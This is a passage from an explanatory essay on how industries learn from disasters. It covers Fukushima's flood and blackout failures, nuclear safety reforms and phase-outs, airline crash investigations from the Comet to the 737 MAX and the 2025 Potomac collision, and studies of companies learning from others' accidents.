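A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. Pumps carry the heat away, and most of them need electricity. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had put generators and batteries low down in the buildings to protect them from earthquakes. The buildings stood only 10 metres above the sea. Meshkati and Ryu (2014), in *Onagawa*, explain that in 1967 TEPCO had cut 25 metres off a 35-metre natural seawall to reduce construction costs and make it easier to bring in equipment.

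TEPCO originally planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that waves from a Chilean earthquake had reached at a nearby port in 1960. It later raised the figure to 5.7 metres and then to 6.1, and lifted some pump motors to match. In March 2011 the water reached 14 to 15 metres.

The flood disabled eleven of the twelve generators in service, the seawater pumps, and the batteries of two of the three reactors. Operators took batteries from their own cars to get some instruments working. In the first reactor, the fuel began to melt three or four hours after the earthquake. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel blew up three of the reactor buildings, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

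A government committee criticised the operators for reacting slowly. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) argues that this was unfair, because the operators had neither the equipment nor the training for a total loss of power and had almost no time to improvise. The most important mistakes were made before the earthquake.

### Flooded plants in France and India

On 27 December 1999, a storm pushed water from the Gironde estuary over the dike of the Blayais nuclear plant in south-western France. The water entered two reactor units and disabled pumps and electrical equipment, but the staff kept the reactors cool. The French regulator treated this near miss as a failure of flood planning nationwide and ordered all 19 nuclear stations to reassess their flood risk and waterproof the rooms that held emergency equipment. The work took seven years and cost €110 million, or about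 €6 million per station.

Japan's government later estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. At the French price, flood protection would have paid for itself if it had lowered the chance of such an accident by about one in 15,000 over the plant's remaining life. Flood protection might have cost ten times as much in Japan, where the waves are bigger, and still have been good value.

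News of the Blayais flood reached Japan easily, since Japan belonged to the Nuclear Energy Agency, where experts studied the flood between 1999 and 2001. Belgium took the flood into account when it reviewed its own plants in 2006–2007, although its companies hadn't carried out all the recommendations by 2011. Japanese safety experts also knew about the flood, according to industry officials whom Acton and Hibbs consulted, but didn't rigorously re-examine Japan's plants.

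The next warning came in December 2004, when the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded a pump house at the Madras nuclear plant in India and one reactor had to shut down. In January 2006 Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), set up a study group on flooding, which the power companies attended. According to a paper from that August, quoted in The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012), a 14-metre tsunami could flood the turbine buildings at Fukushima and disable the power equipment.

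This was only a what-if calculation, not a prediction of the disaster. TEPCO's *Study Group on Flooding and actions taken in response* (2012) explains that the group assumed water standing one metre above the ground, without asking how likely this was. The ground at two of the plant's six reactors is 13 metres above the sea, which apparently explains the 14 metres. Even so, the group had found out what a flood would do. NISA then told the companies, orally, that large waves could disable low-lying seawater pumps and damage reactor cores, and that plants with small margins should consider specific measures. It asked that the companies' top managers be told. At TEPCO the message reached the general manager of the nuclear division, and the company concluded that its existing tsunami estimate was safe enough.

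### Estimates of a larger tsunami

By then TEPCO had reason to doubt that estimate. In 2002 a government earthquake research body had said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast, including the stretch opposite Fukushima, where none had been recorded. Between 2007 and 2009, TEPCO applied this assumption and calculated that the resulting tsunami would reach about 15 metres at the plant. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, TEPCO and NISA both decided the matter needed more study. TEPCO asked a society of civil engineers to review the method and did nothing to protect the generators in the meantime.

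Geologists had also found sand that a huge tsunami had carried inland in 869. At a meeting in June 2009, an expert asked why TEPCO's new safety report didn't mention that tsunami. *Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late?* (Miyasaka, 2021) recounts that TEPCO called it a topic for research, and that NISA's officials promised to cover it in the final report. The final report was due that month, but TEPCO had privately moved the deadline to January 2016. On 7 March 2011, TEPCO told NISA that a tsunami could exceed 10 metres. A tsunami higher than that struck four days later.

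Scientists disagreed about the danger, and none of these calculations assumed an earthquake as strong as the one that came. Companies receive many alarming studies, and the right one is easier to pick out afterwards. But TEPCO could have put watertight doors on a generator room before the science was settled. It treated doubt about the size of the wave as a reason to wait, although a flood could cost far more than the doors.

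### American precautions against a blackout

Japan's rules hardly considered a long loss of power. Since 1988 the United States had required nuclear plants to withstand a total loss of mains and generator power for several hours. Japanese guidelines of 1990 exempted plants from planning for a long blackout, because engineers would soon repair the lines or the generators. In 1993 a Japanese working group studied American cases and judged such a blackout less likely in Japan, where the power supply was more reliable. This was distancing based on a fact. Japan's grid was very reliable on ordinary days, but that did not protect plants from an event that could wreck the lines and the generators within an hour.

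After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American regulator, the NRC, ordered further measures, known as B.5.b. Under guidance from 2006, plants had to keep portable batteries and compressed air, write instructions for working the vents and cooling systems by hand, and train operators to use them, according to *NISA kept U.S. plans for nuke plant failure to itself*. Fukushima's operators lacked this equipment, these instructions and this training. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) concluded that the measures might have prevented the accident, and blamed NISA for not passing them on.

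NISA officials heard about the measures at briefings in the United States in 2006 and 2008, but the Americans forbade them to take notes or tell anyone else, even the power companies. The Japan Times' *NRC briefed NISA on contingencies, Tepco in dark* (2012) reports this from a NISA official. The NRC presumably wanted to keep the plans from terrorists, but its secrecy also excluded operators who needed them. Some information was public, though, including related reports that American engineering bodies released in December 2006 and an official notice about the requirement in April 2008. TEPCO (2012), in a review of its own failings, asked why it hadn't looked into what was going on.

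### Onagawa

The National Diet of Japan's commission found that TEPCO judged a warning about tsunami risk by whether it might force reactors to stop or weaken the company in court, and that the industry lobbied against stricter rules. NISA, the nuclear regulator, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It once told the companies that they needn't consider a long blackout, then asked them to write the justification. The IAEA put more weight on a shared assumption that Japanese plants were so safe that a major accident was unthinkable. Japanese law didn't require companies to reassess old plants against new knowledge about floods.

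The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, went further and traced the accident to Japanese culture, including obedience and a reluctance to question authority. The Onagawa plant is hard to fit into that explanation. It belongs to a smaller company, Tohoku Electric, which had the same regulator and national culture. The plant was 60 kilometres nearer the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi and met a tsunami of about the same height, but all three of its reactors shut down safely, and people who had lost their homes lived in its gym for three months.

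Tohoku Electric's first surveys had suggested that tsunamis there averaged about 3 metres, but it built its plant at almost five times that height. Meshkati and Ryu give much of the credit to Yanosuke Hirai, a vice president who insisted on protection against natural disasters, and to the safety culture that grew up around him.

Culture may not fully explain why Onagawa survived. According to Japanese government figures cited by the American Nuclear Society, the earthquake lowered the coast by about a metre, leaving the site at 13.8 metres against a 13-metre wave. Onagawa also kept one of its outside power lines. TEPCO's other plant on that coast, Fukushima Daini, survived under the same management as Daiichi, but it had higher ground, a smaller wave and one working power line. Height and luck explain a good deal, although people at Tohoku Electric chose Onagawa's height.

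A local government's warning saved the Tokai Daini plant, further south. Officials in Ibaraki prefecture noticed that their new hazard map showed a higher flood than the plant's design allowed for, and told the owner. By March 2011 the company had built a wall around its seawater pumps but had sealed the pipe openings in only one of the two pits. Water entered the other pit and disabled a pump there, so the plant lost one of its three emergency generators. Without the wall and the partial sealing, it would almost certainly have lost all three.

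### Fixing the fault

Within weeks, European governments agreed to put their reactors through *stress tests*. The tests estimated how severe a flood or earthquake would have to be before a plant failed, and how much time staff would have to respond if they lost all power and cooling. An ordinary safety review checks only whether a plant can withstand the flood or earthquake it was designed for. Teams from other countries then checked the stress test results.

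The European Commission reported in 2012 that no reactor needed to close but nearly all needed improvements, at a total cost of €10–25 billion. At four reactors, staff would have had less than an hour to restore power or cooling. Thirty-two had no filtered vents, which German experts had recommended after Chernobyl. *Fukushima 10 Years On* (Dalton, 2021) reports that by March 2021 virtually all IAEA member states with nuclear plants had carried out stress tests.

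In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing power and cooling at every reactor on a site at once. The industry's answer, FLEX, builds on the measures of the previous decade. Each plant keeps portable pumps, generators and hoses in protected stores, and two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, can send more within 24 hours. The advantage is that nobody has to predict what will cause the blackout. But staff must be able to reach the equipment and connect it in time, which would have been very hard at Fukushima's first reactor.

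China stopped approving new reactors five days after the earthquake and inspected its existing ones. It resumed approvals in October 2012, but only for newer designs at coastal sites, and from 2022 to 2025 it approved ten or more reactors a year. The pause gave the authorities time to look for the fault and was never meant as a retreat from nuclear power.

Governments were less willing to bind one another after Fukushima than they had been after Chernobyl. The Option Space points out that Fukushima produced a non-binding action plan, whereas Chernobyl had produced two treaties within months. Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety so that old plants would have to move towards the standards for new ones. The United States and others objected, and in 2015 the members adopted a declaration of principles instead. The operators' association, WANO, did tighten its rules and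 began to review every plant about once every four years.

### Giving up the technology

Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors in 2011 and the last three in April 2023. This was a response to nuclear power in general, not to the specific fault at Fukushima. Germany's reactor experts had just reported that its plants had sturdier power supplies than Fukushima Daiichi, with extra generators that could survive an external disaster. A 2002 law had already scheduled the plants to close by the early 2020s. Angela Merkel's government extended their lives by an average of 12 years in 2010, then reversed that decision after the accident.

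Japan's shutdown had elements of both responses. One by one, its reactors stopped for routine inspections and couldn't restart, at first because of public opposition and later because they had to meet new standards. From September 2013 to August 2015, the country generated no nuclear power.

Two groups of economists have tried to estimate how many people died because of these closures. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) studies electricity prices in Japan, which rose by up to 38% in some regions as companies replaced nuclear power with imported fuel. Some regions had relied on nuclear power much more than others, so the study could compare places where prices rose a lot with places where they rose little. People facing higher prices used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes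 less. The paper estimates at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population, or about 4,600 nationwide if the rest of the country reacted in the same way. By comparison, it puts deaths from the evacuation at 1,232 and reports no known deaths from radiation. Later official counts of deaths from the hardships of the disaster in Fukushima prefecture exceed 2,300.

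People saved electricity because the government urged them to as well as because prices rose, and more expensive fuel and a weaker yen would have raised bills somewhat even with the reactors running. The comparison between regions reduces these problems but may not remove them. The government could also have helped poor households with their heating while keeping the reactors closed. A more basic objection is that the study compares the harm from closing the reactors with the harm from an accident that had already happened. The relevant benefit of closure was a lower risk of the next accident, at plants whose generators were still in the wrong place. That is a good reason to stop the most exposed reactors until they were waterproofed, but a much weaker reason to close almost all of them for years.

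Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from German power plants to train a model that predicts how each plant would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In the 2019 draft of *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, they estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from some 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Their estimate in the published version (2022) is €3–8 billion a year, still mostly from pollution.

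The 1,100 deaths work out at about 140 a year for each of the eight reactors that closed in 2011. Acton and Hibbs calculated that the world had seen one major release of radiation for every 7,500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a release would have to kill about a million people for the closures to prevent as many deaths as they caused. The conclusion that the closures led to a net loss of life would hold even if the German figure were several times too high.

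The estimate depends on what Germany would otherwise have done. The model takes the growth of wind and solar power as given, but the exit from nuclear power may have strengthened support for them. If Germany would otherwise have followed the 2002 law rather than Merkel's extension, many of the reactors would have closed within the decade anyway, and Fukushima would account for fewer of the deaths. The results are also not evidence against flood barriers or portable pumps, because these let a reactor keep running.

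### After the alarm

Governments have since reversed much of their avoidance of nuclear power. Belgium's parliament repealed its nuclear phase-out law in May 2025, after the war in Ukraine made gas expensive and its supply insecure. Germany has not reopened its plants, which their owners are dismantling. Japan's 2025 energy plan dropped the aim of minimising reliance on nuclear power. By January 2026, fifteen Japanese reactors had restarted, compared with 54 in service before the accident. One is at Onagawa, which could not restart until October 2024 despite its record and now has a 29-metre seawall.

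The physical improvements have mostly stayed in place, partly because governments wrote them into law while people still cared. A 2014 directive requires European Union countries to review a chosen safety topic together at least every six years, and they have so far covered ageing equipment and fire. In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a more independent regulator, which applies new standards to old plants. In 2020 the regulator made a reactor at Sendai, in southern Japan, shut down because its owner had missed a deadline for building a backup control centre. In 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because of a possible active fault under the plant at Tsuruga.

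Requirements to keep up with new knowledge have fared worse, although that was the lesson TEPCO had missed. After Fukushima, the NRC made American companies recalculate their flood and earthquake risks, and most plants turned out to face floods beyond their original design. In January 2019 the commissioners made the portable equipment permanently compulsory, but voted 3–2 to drop a general requirement that it withstand the recalculated hazards, choosing to address them case by case. After the accident, Japan limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of 20. A 2023 law lets owners exclude the years a reactor spent shut down from that limit, a change that one of the regulator's five commissioners voted against.

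At Hamaoka, on the coast south-west of Tokyo, Chubu Electric began preparing to build a seawall in April 2011, within weeks of the disaster, and eventually raised it to 22 metres. In January 2026 the company admitted that it might have selected earthquake data to make the expected shaking at the plant look weaker. The regulator, which had been acting on an informant's tip, suspended its review of the restart.

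## Airline crashes and the system that spreads their lessons

Aviation regulators have less freedom to ignore foreign accidents than Japan's nuclear regulator had to ignore a flood at a French plant. A treaty specifies who investigates a plane crash and who receives the findings, and a fault in one aircraft can lead to a legal order to every airline that flies the same type, sometimes within days.

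### Investigation without blame

The treaty is the Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency. The convention's Annex 13, which dates from 1951, sets the rules for investigating accidents. Under these rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators don't apportion blame or liability. Police and courts can still pursue the people responsible, but only separately. The annex limits their access to cockpit recordings and witness statements because a pilot who expects her interview to be read out in court will tell investigators as little as she can.

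The country where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, can each send a representative, who can examine the wreckage, question witnesses and comment on the draft report. If an Irish-registered Boeing flown by a Turkish airline crashes in Kenya, Kenya leads, and Ireland, Turkey and the United States can take part. The representatives bring advisers from the manufacturer and the airline. These advisers have an interest in the outcome, but they know the aircraft best and their companies will have to fix any problems. The leading country should send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish the final one within a year if it can.

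The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates airline crashes in the United States and issues safety recommendations, which nobody is required to follow. It is independent of the regulator, the FAA. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, it adopted 1,436 investigation reports that year, on all kinds of transport, issued 131 new safety recommendations, and represented the United States in three foreign air investigations.

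### From a finding to an order

When investigators find a fault in an aircraft, the regulator in the country where it was designed decides what to do. The manufacturer usually works out a repair and describes it in a bulletin. The regulator can then issue an *airworthiness directive*, which makes it illegal to fly the aircraft after a certain date without the repair. The regulator sends the directive to the other countries where aircraft of that type are registered, and most of them adopt it. An airline that ignores a directive has to stop flying the aircraft, whereas the American chemical industry relied on persuasion to get its laggards to comply.

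A directive can only deal with a fault in a machine. A lesson about training, radio language or flight routes has to go through ordinary rule-making, which takes much longer. ICAO can set a worldwide standard, but a country can formally opt out of it.

### Metal fatigue and the Comet

The British company de Havilland built the Comet, the first jet airliner, which entered service in 1952. On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying its Comets, made dozens of changes to cover every cause it could think of, and resumed flights on 23 March without knowing what had caused the crash. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

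Government scientists then put a whole Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the change in pressure on each flight. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin burst at the corner of an opening. The cause was metal fatigue, in which cracks grow under repeated loads that the metal could easily bear once. De Havilland had tested a section of cabin in a similar way before the crashes, and it had lasted 18,000 cycles. But engineers had earlier put that section under unusually high pressure, which accidentally made the metal around the corners more resistant to fatigue.

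Britain held a public inquiry and published the findings in 1955, so de Havilland's competitors could learn from them for free. John Cunningham, the Comet's chief test pilot, recalled people from Boeing and Douglas privately admitting that the same thing would have happened to them. By the time a redesigned Comet entered service in 1958, Boeing's 707 was about to overtake it, and another British company took over de Havilland in 1960. De Havilland suffered commercially for going first, though it may have been no more careless than its competitors.

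The lesson about fatigue took decades to reach its present form. In 1956 American regulators began to let manufacturers rely on *fail-safe* design, in which a second part carries the load if the first cracks. In 1977 the tailplane broke off a Boeing 707 near Lusaka, Zambia. The tailplane had a fail-safe structure, but nobody had found the crack in the first part before the second gave way. The following year the United States required manufacturers of new aircraft types to calculate how fast cracks would grow and how often airlines should look for them. Regulators added special inspections for old aircraft after 1988, when part of the roof tore off a 19-year-old Boeing 737 over Hawaii and a flight attendant died.

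### Teamwork in the cockpit

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided in fog on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The captain of the KLM plane began taking off without permission while a Pan Am plane was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am plane was clear. The captain said emphatically that it was, and nobody in the cockpit challenged him again. He was one of KLM's most senior training pilots and had appeared in its advertisements, so it was hard for other airlines to dismiss the crash as the work of a bad pilot.

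One simple remedy was to reserve the word "take-off" for giving, confirming or cancelling permission to take off. Controllers and pilots now say "departure" the rest of the time. Teaching captains to listen and junior officers to speak up was harder. In December 1978 a United Airlines crew in Oregon spent so long on a problem with the landing gear that they ran out of fuel. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough, and ten people died. The NTSB recommended training in teamwork, NASA held a workshop for airlines in 1979, and United began a full course in 1981. This training became known as *crew resource management*.

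The FAA did not require crew resource management training at all large American airlines until a 1995 rule, which gave them until 1998 to train their pilots. That deadline came 21 years after Tenerife, although many airlines had started voluntarily long before. The evidence that the training prevents crashes is weaker than its reputation suggests. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed the evaluations in 2006 and found that crews generally liked the courses and often behaved differently afterwards, but the studies couldn't establish whether the training made flying safer. Crashes are too rare for an airline to compare the crash rates of trained and untrained crews.

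### The hill near Dulles airport

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. The controller cleared it for the approach. The crew thought this meant they could descend at once to the altitude for the final part of the approach, and flew into Mount Weather in Virginia. All 92 people on board died.

Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake at night and narrowly missed the same hill. They discovered this after landing and reported it to a new internal safety programme. United sent a notice to all its pilots, but according to Aviation Safety, a magazine for pilots, the warning was not shared outside the airline, so TWA's pilots never received it.

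US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA* quotes the NTSB's finding that both TWA and the US Air Force had told the FAA that pilots might take "cleared for the approach" as permission to descend without restriction. TWA therefore knew of the hazard, but it lacked the vivid example that United had from its near miss. The NTSB called it "most unfortunate" that the near miss had not led to an open report and a wider warning.

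The NTSB recommended a national system for reporting aviation incidents, and the FAA started one in 1975. But pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA agreed to let NASA run the system, since NASA had technical expertise and no power to punish anyone. NASA's staff can telephone a pilot for more detail, but they remove the names before adding the report to the database. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional breach of the rules if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

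Reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), probably more because of growing trust and traffic than growing danger. Some of the faults are small and specific, such as the confusing taxiway signs at a Louisiana airport and the instrument failure in an early 747 that NASA ASRS lists among its alerts. Other countries copied the idea, and NASA counts 13 with similar systems.

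Confidential reports can't show how often something happens, because nobody knows how many pilots don't report it. NASA also can't make anyone act on the information it shares.

### How much safer passengers became

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, calculated the risk of death for each time a passenger boards a scheduled flight anywhere in the world:

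| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39, or about 7% a year. In 2025 the three deadliest crashes killed 331 passengers: 229 on an Air India jet at Ahmedabad, 60 at Washington and 42 on an old Antonov in the Russian Far East. With about five billion boardings that year, the risk was about 1 in 15 million, or slightly higher with smaller crashes included, which is roughly the same as in 2018–22. A single year is a poor guide, however, because without the Air India crash the risk would have been about 1 in 49 million.

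Some of this improvement would have happened without lessons from crashes. Airlines bought more reliable engines partly because breakdowns are expensive, and better navigation saves fuel. Airbus's accident statistics also show that its latest generation of jets, whose computers stop pilots from flying too slowly or banking too steeply, crashes less often than the previous one.

Technology can't be the whole explanation, because airlines worldwide fly the same few types of aircraft. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by their safety records and found that the risk in 2018–22 was 36.5 times as high in the worst group as in the best. Sorting countries by their records makes some gap inevitable, and some countries have older fleets, worse airports or more mountains. But a gap that large suggests training, maintenance and supervision matter a great deal.

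Better technology and learning are also hard to separate because crashes often determine which technology airlines have to buy. Engineers had already invented an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Soon after TWA 514 hit Mount Weather, the FAA ordered U.S. airlines to install it in their large jets within about a year. The alarm's rapid spread was therefore a response to disasters. Elimination probably contributed little, since ValuJet survived its crash and Pan Am closed mainly for other reasons.

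### Two crashes of the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high. Software called MCAS relied on that one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement.

The same aircraft had nearly crashed the day before. An off-duty pilot was riding in the cockpit, and the crew regained control by switching off the motor that was moving the tail. They recorded some of the warnings in the logbook but not how they had regained control. The lesson failed to reach the next crew on the same aircraft, whereas at Mount Weather a lesson had failed to pass between airlines.

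The system for spreading lessons then worked quickly. Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots to use an existing procedure if the tail moved by itself. The directive did not name MCAS, but Boeing described the software to airlines a few days later and began working on a fix.

In early December the FAA estimated that if nobody corrected the software, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two to three years. The estimate, which looked damning when a committee of Congress published it a year later, assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Only about 350 were flying at the time. If the risk was the same for each aircraft, the chance of another crash in the six months or so before the correction was only about 1–2%, which makes the FAA's decision to let the aircraft keep flying easier to understand.

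The estimate was doubtful, though. By a rough count of deliveries, the MAX had flown for about 150 aircraft-years before the first crash. At the FAA's estimated rate, the chance of a crash that early would also have been only 1–2%. The crash therefore gave good reason to suspect that the true risk was much higher, and that the FAA had expected too much of pilots facing several alarms at once.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing 157 people. The pilots knew about the directive and switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA's warning had reached the pilots in time, but its remedy was inadequate.

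Other countries usually follow the regulator of the country that designed an aircraft, but many grounded the MAX before the United States did. China grounded it on 11 March, and Indonesia followed the same day, while the FAA announced the aircraft was still airworthy. Singapore, Australia, Britain, the European Union and India acted on 12 March. Canada grounded it on 13 March, and the United States did so a few hours later. The FAA said it had been waiting for data, and it acted once satellite tracking and wreckage linked the two crashes. China's regulator had thought it enough that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off within five months.

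The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how often it could push the nose down. The agency also acted faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX with 177 people on board. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day. The NTSB later found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the plane.

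### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following Route 4, an official helicopter path along the Potomac River with a 200-foot altitude limit. A helicopter at that height over the river's east bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet landing on runway 33.

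In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told Congress about evidence that people had missed before the collision. A military helicopter and a regional jet had nearly collided in the same area in 2013. A group of the airport's controllers then proposed moving or closing that part of the helicopter route, and repeated the proposal in later years. They recalled getting no explanation of why their superiors didn't adopt it. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter charts, but the agency replied that such marks were for movements on the ground.

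Many more warnings followed. Pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and planes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. Radar data from 2018 to early 2025 contained 348 cases in which a helicopter on Route 4 or a connecting route came within 500 feet of a plane. An FAA computer system flagged 874 risky events in the area over three years, but the staff who reviewed them mostly checked for rule violations and classified none as a near collision.

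Much of this information never reached the people who could have used it. Helicopter operators often didn't know they had set off collision alarms in airliners, and one that found out changed its procedures. The Army didn't take part in the main data-sharing programme, and the airline had no access to the radar data. The FAA had both the reports and the radar data but didn't recognise the risk.

The near miss in 2013 had not led the FAA to change the route, but the crash did within weeks. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urgently recommended closing the dangerous part of Route 4 whenever planes were using runway 33. Three days later the FAA removed that section from its charts altogether.

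In January 2026 the NTSB added 50 recommendations, all set out in *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*. Thirty-three were for the FAA, eight for the Army and the rest for other bodies. Their subjects included helicopter routes, controllers' workload and data sharing.

The most disputed recommendation concerned ADS-B. Most aircraft in busy airspace must have ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but they need not have ADS-B In, which receives the broadcasts and shows pilots the traffic around them. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026) reports that since 2008 the NTSB has wanted ADS-B In to be compulsory. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA told the board that it would not pursue more ADS-B requirements for the time being.

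Supporters of the technology have sometimes promised too much. Senator Ted Cruz said it would have saved all 67 lives. In the NTSB's simulation, the jet's pilots would have heard their first warning 59 seconds before the collision, instead of about 20, and the warning would have told them where to look. That would have given them a much better chance, but they would still have had to find the helicopter in the dark and avoid it.

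The Senate unanimously passed a bill called the ROTOR Act in December 2025 to require ADS-B In. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* describes the objections in the House of Representatives, mainly about the cost for owners of small aircraft. Homendy answered that a portable receiver can cost as little as $400, while fitting an airliner costs about $50,000. The armed forces worried that anyone with a tracking app can follow an aircraft that broadcasts its position. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) recounts the House vote in February 2026, which was 264–133 for the bill, one vote short of the two thirds needed under the procedure the House was using.

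House leaders had their own bill, the ALERT Act, which left more to the FAA and gave the military more exemptions. The NTSB refused to support it at first. In March, the board said in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the revised bill would address the recommendations. The House passed its version, and the two chambers spent months trying to reconcile the bills. In October the Army published its own investigation, which recommended ADS-B In for its flights over cities.

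Daleo (2026), in *Congress’ ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*, reports that 47 of the 50 recommendations were still open as of 20 November 2026. A recommendation can remain open after an agency has started to act on it. For example, Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, reports that controllers are no longer allowed to rely solely on pilots to see and avoid each other. Some recommendations require studies or new equipment, which take time.

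On 7 December the committees reached a final agreement. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), the agreement requires ADS-B In and bars military aircraft from hiding their position on routine flights. Both chambers still had to pass the text before the session ended, or start again in 2027.

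## What studies find about learning from others' accidents and near misses

Famous disasters may give a misleading picture of how companies normally respond to one another's accidents, because most accidents get far less attention. Since about 2000, management researchers have therefore turned to records of hundreds or thousands of events to test whether a company becomes safer as the rest of its industry gains experience of accidents. The studies of American nuclear plants and of Responsible Care instead measured how an industry changed after one disaster or one programme.

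Four studies, all using American data, provide much of the evidence. Haunschild and Sullivan studied airlines in *Learning from Complexity* (2002), and Dahlin and Baum studied freight railroads in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes* (2007). Peter Madsen studied coal mines in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009). Kim and Miner studied banks in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others* (2007), where the "accident" is a bank's collapse or near-collapse.

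| Study | Sample | Outcome | Measure of others' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haunschild and Sullivan | 310 airlines with 1,346 accidents and incidents, 1983–97 | Accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures | Total miles flown by all airlines to date |
| Dahlin and Baum | The largest freight railroads, 1975–2001 | Accident costs per mile of operation | Other railroads' operations and accidents to date |
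| Madsen | 20,864 coal mines with 938 fatal accidents, 1983–2006 | Chance of a fatal accident | Fatal accidents at other mines |
| Kim and Miner | Commercial banks | Whether the bank survived | Failures and near-failures of other banks and savings institutions |

### How much other companies' accidents help

According to BYU, where Madsen worked, the coal mine study found that a fatal accident reduced the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years. It reduced the chance at any other American coal mine by only 2.5–3%.

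Other mines still gained far more in total, because there were so many of them. An average mine has a fatal accident once every 250 years, so cutting one mine's risk by 85% prevents about 0.003 fatal accidents a year. The whole industry had about 39 a year, so a 2.5% reduction prevents about one.

Both estimates are uncertain. At the average rate, the mines that had the 938 fatal accidents would have had only seven or eight more within two years, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Those mines are probably larger and riskier than average, which would make the real numbers higher, but the estimate still depends on a fairly small number of accidents that didn't happen. The estimate for other mines looks too large. If each of 39 accidents a year lowered the risk at every mine by 2.5%, together they would lower it by more than 60% (0.975^39 ≈ 0.37). Some of the estimated reduction may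 have come from new equipment that reached many mines over the same period.

In the airline study, Haunschild and Sullivan used the industry's total miles, not other airlines' accidents, to measure what an airline could learn from the others. They acknowledge that the total also reflects better technology and stricter regulation. Among airlines that flew many types of aircraft, a 10% rise in the total went with about 0.27 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, roughly a tenth of their average rate. The effect remained when the researchers compared each airline with itself over time, so the closure of careless airlines can't explain it. But its size isn't credible, because the total rose about nineteen-fold during the study, and the same arithmetic would then predict a fall three times as large as the average rate.

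*Specialists*, which flew one type of aircraft or only a few, showed no such benefit, even though they had more room to improve. They had 7.4 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 2.8 for generalists. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that generalists are more likely to have departments that analyse industry data, and that regulators may put more pressure on them.

Large airlines can also fail to adopt each other's remedies, even when they fly the same aircraft. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the Concorde's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them.

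Specialists did learn from their own accidents when the causes varied. The study measured variety as

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

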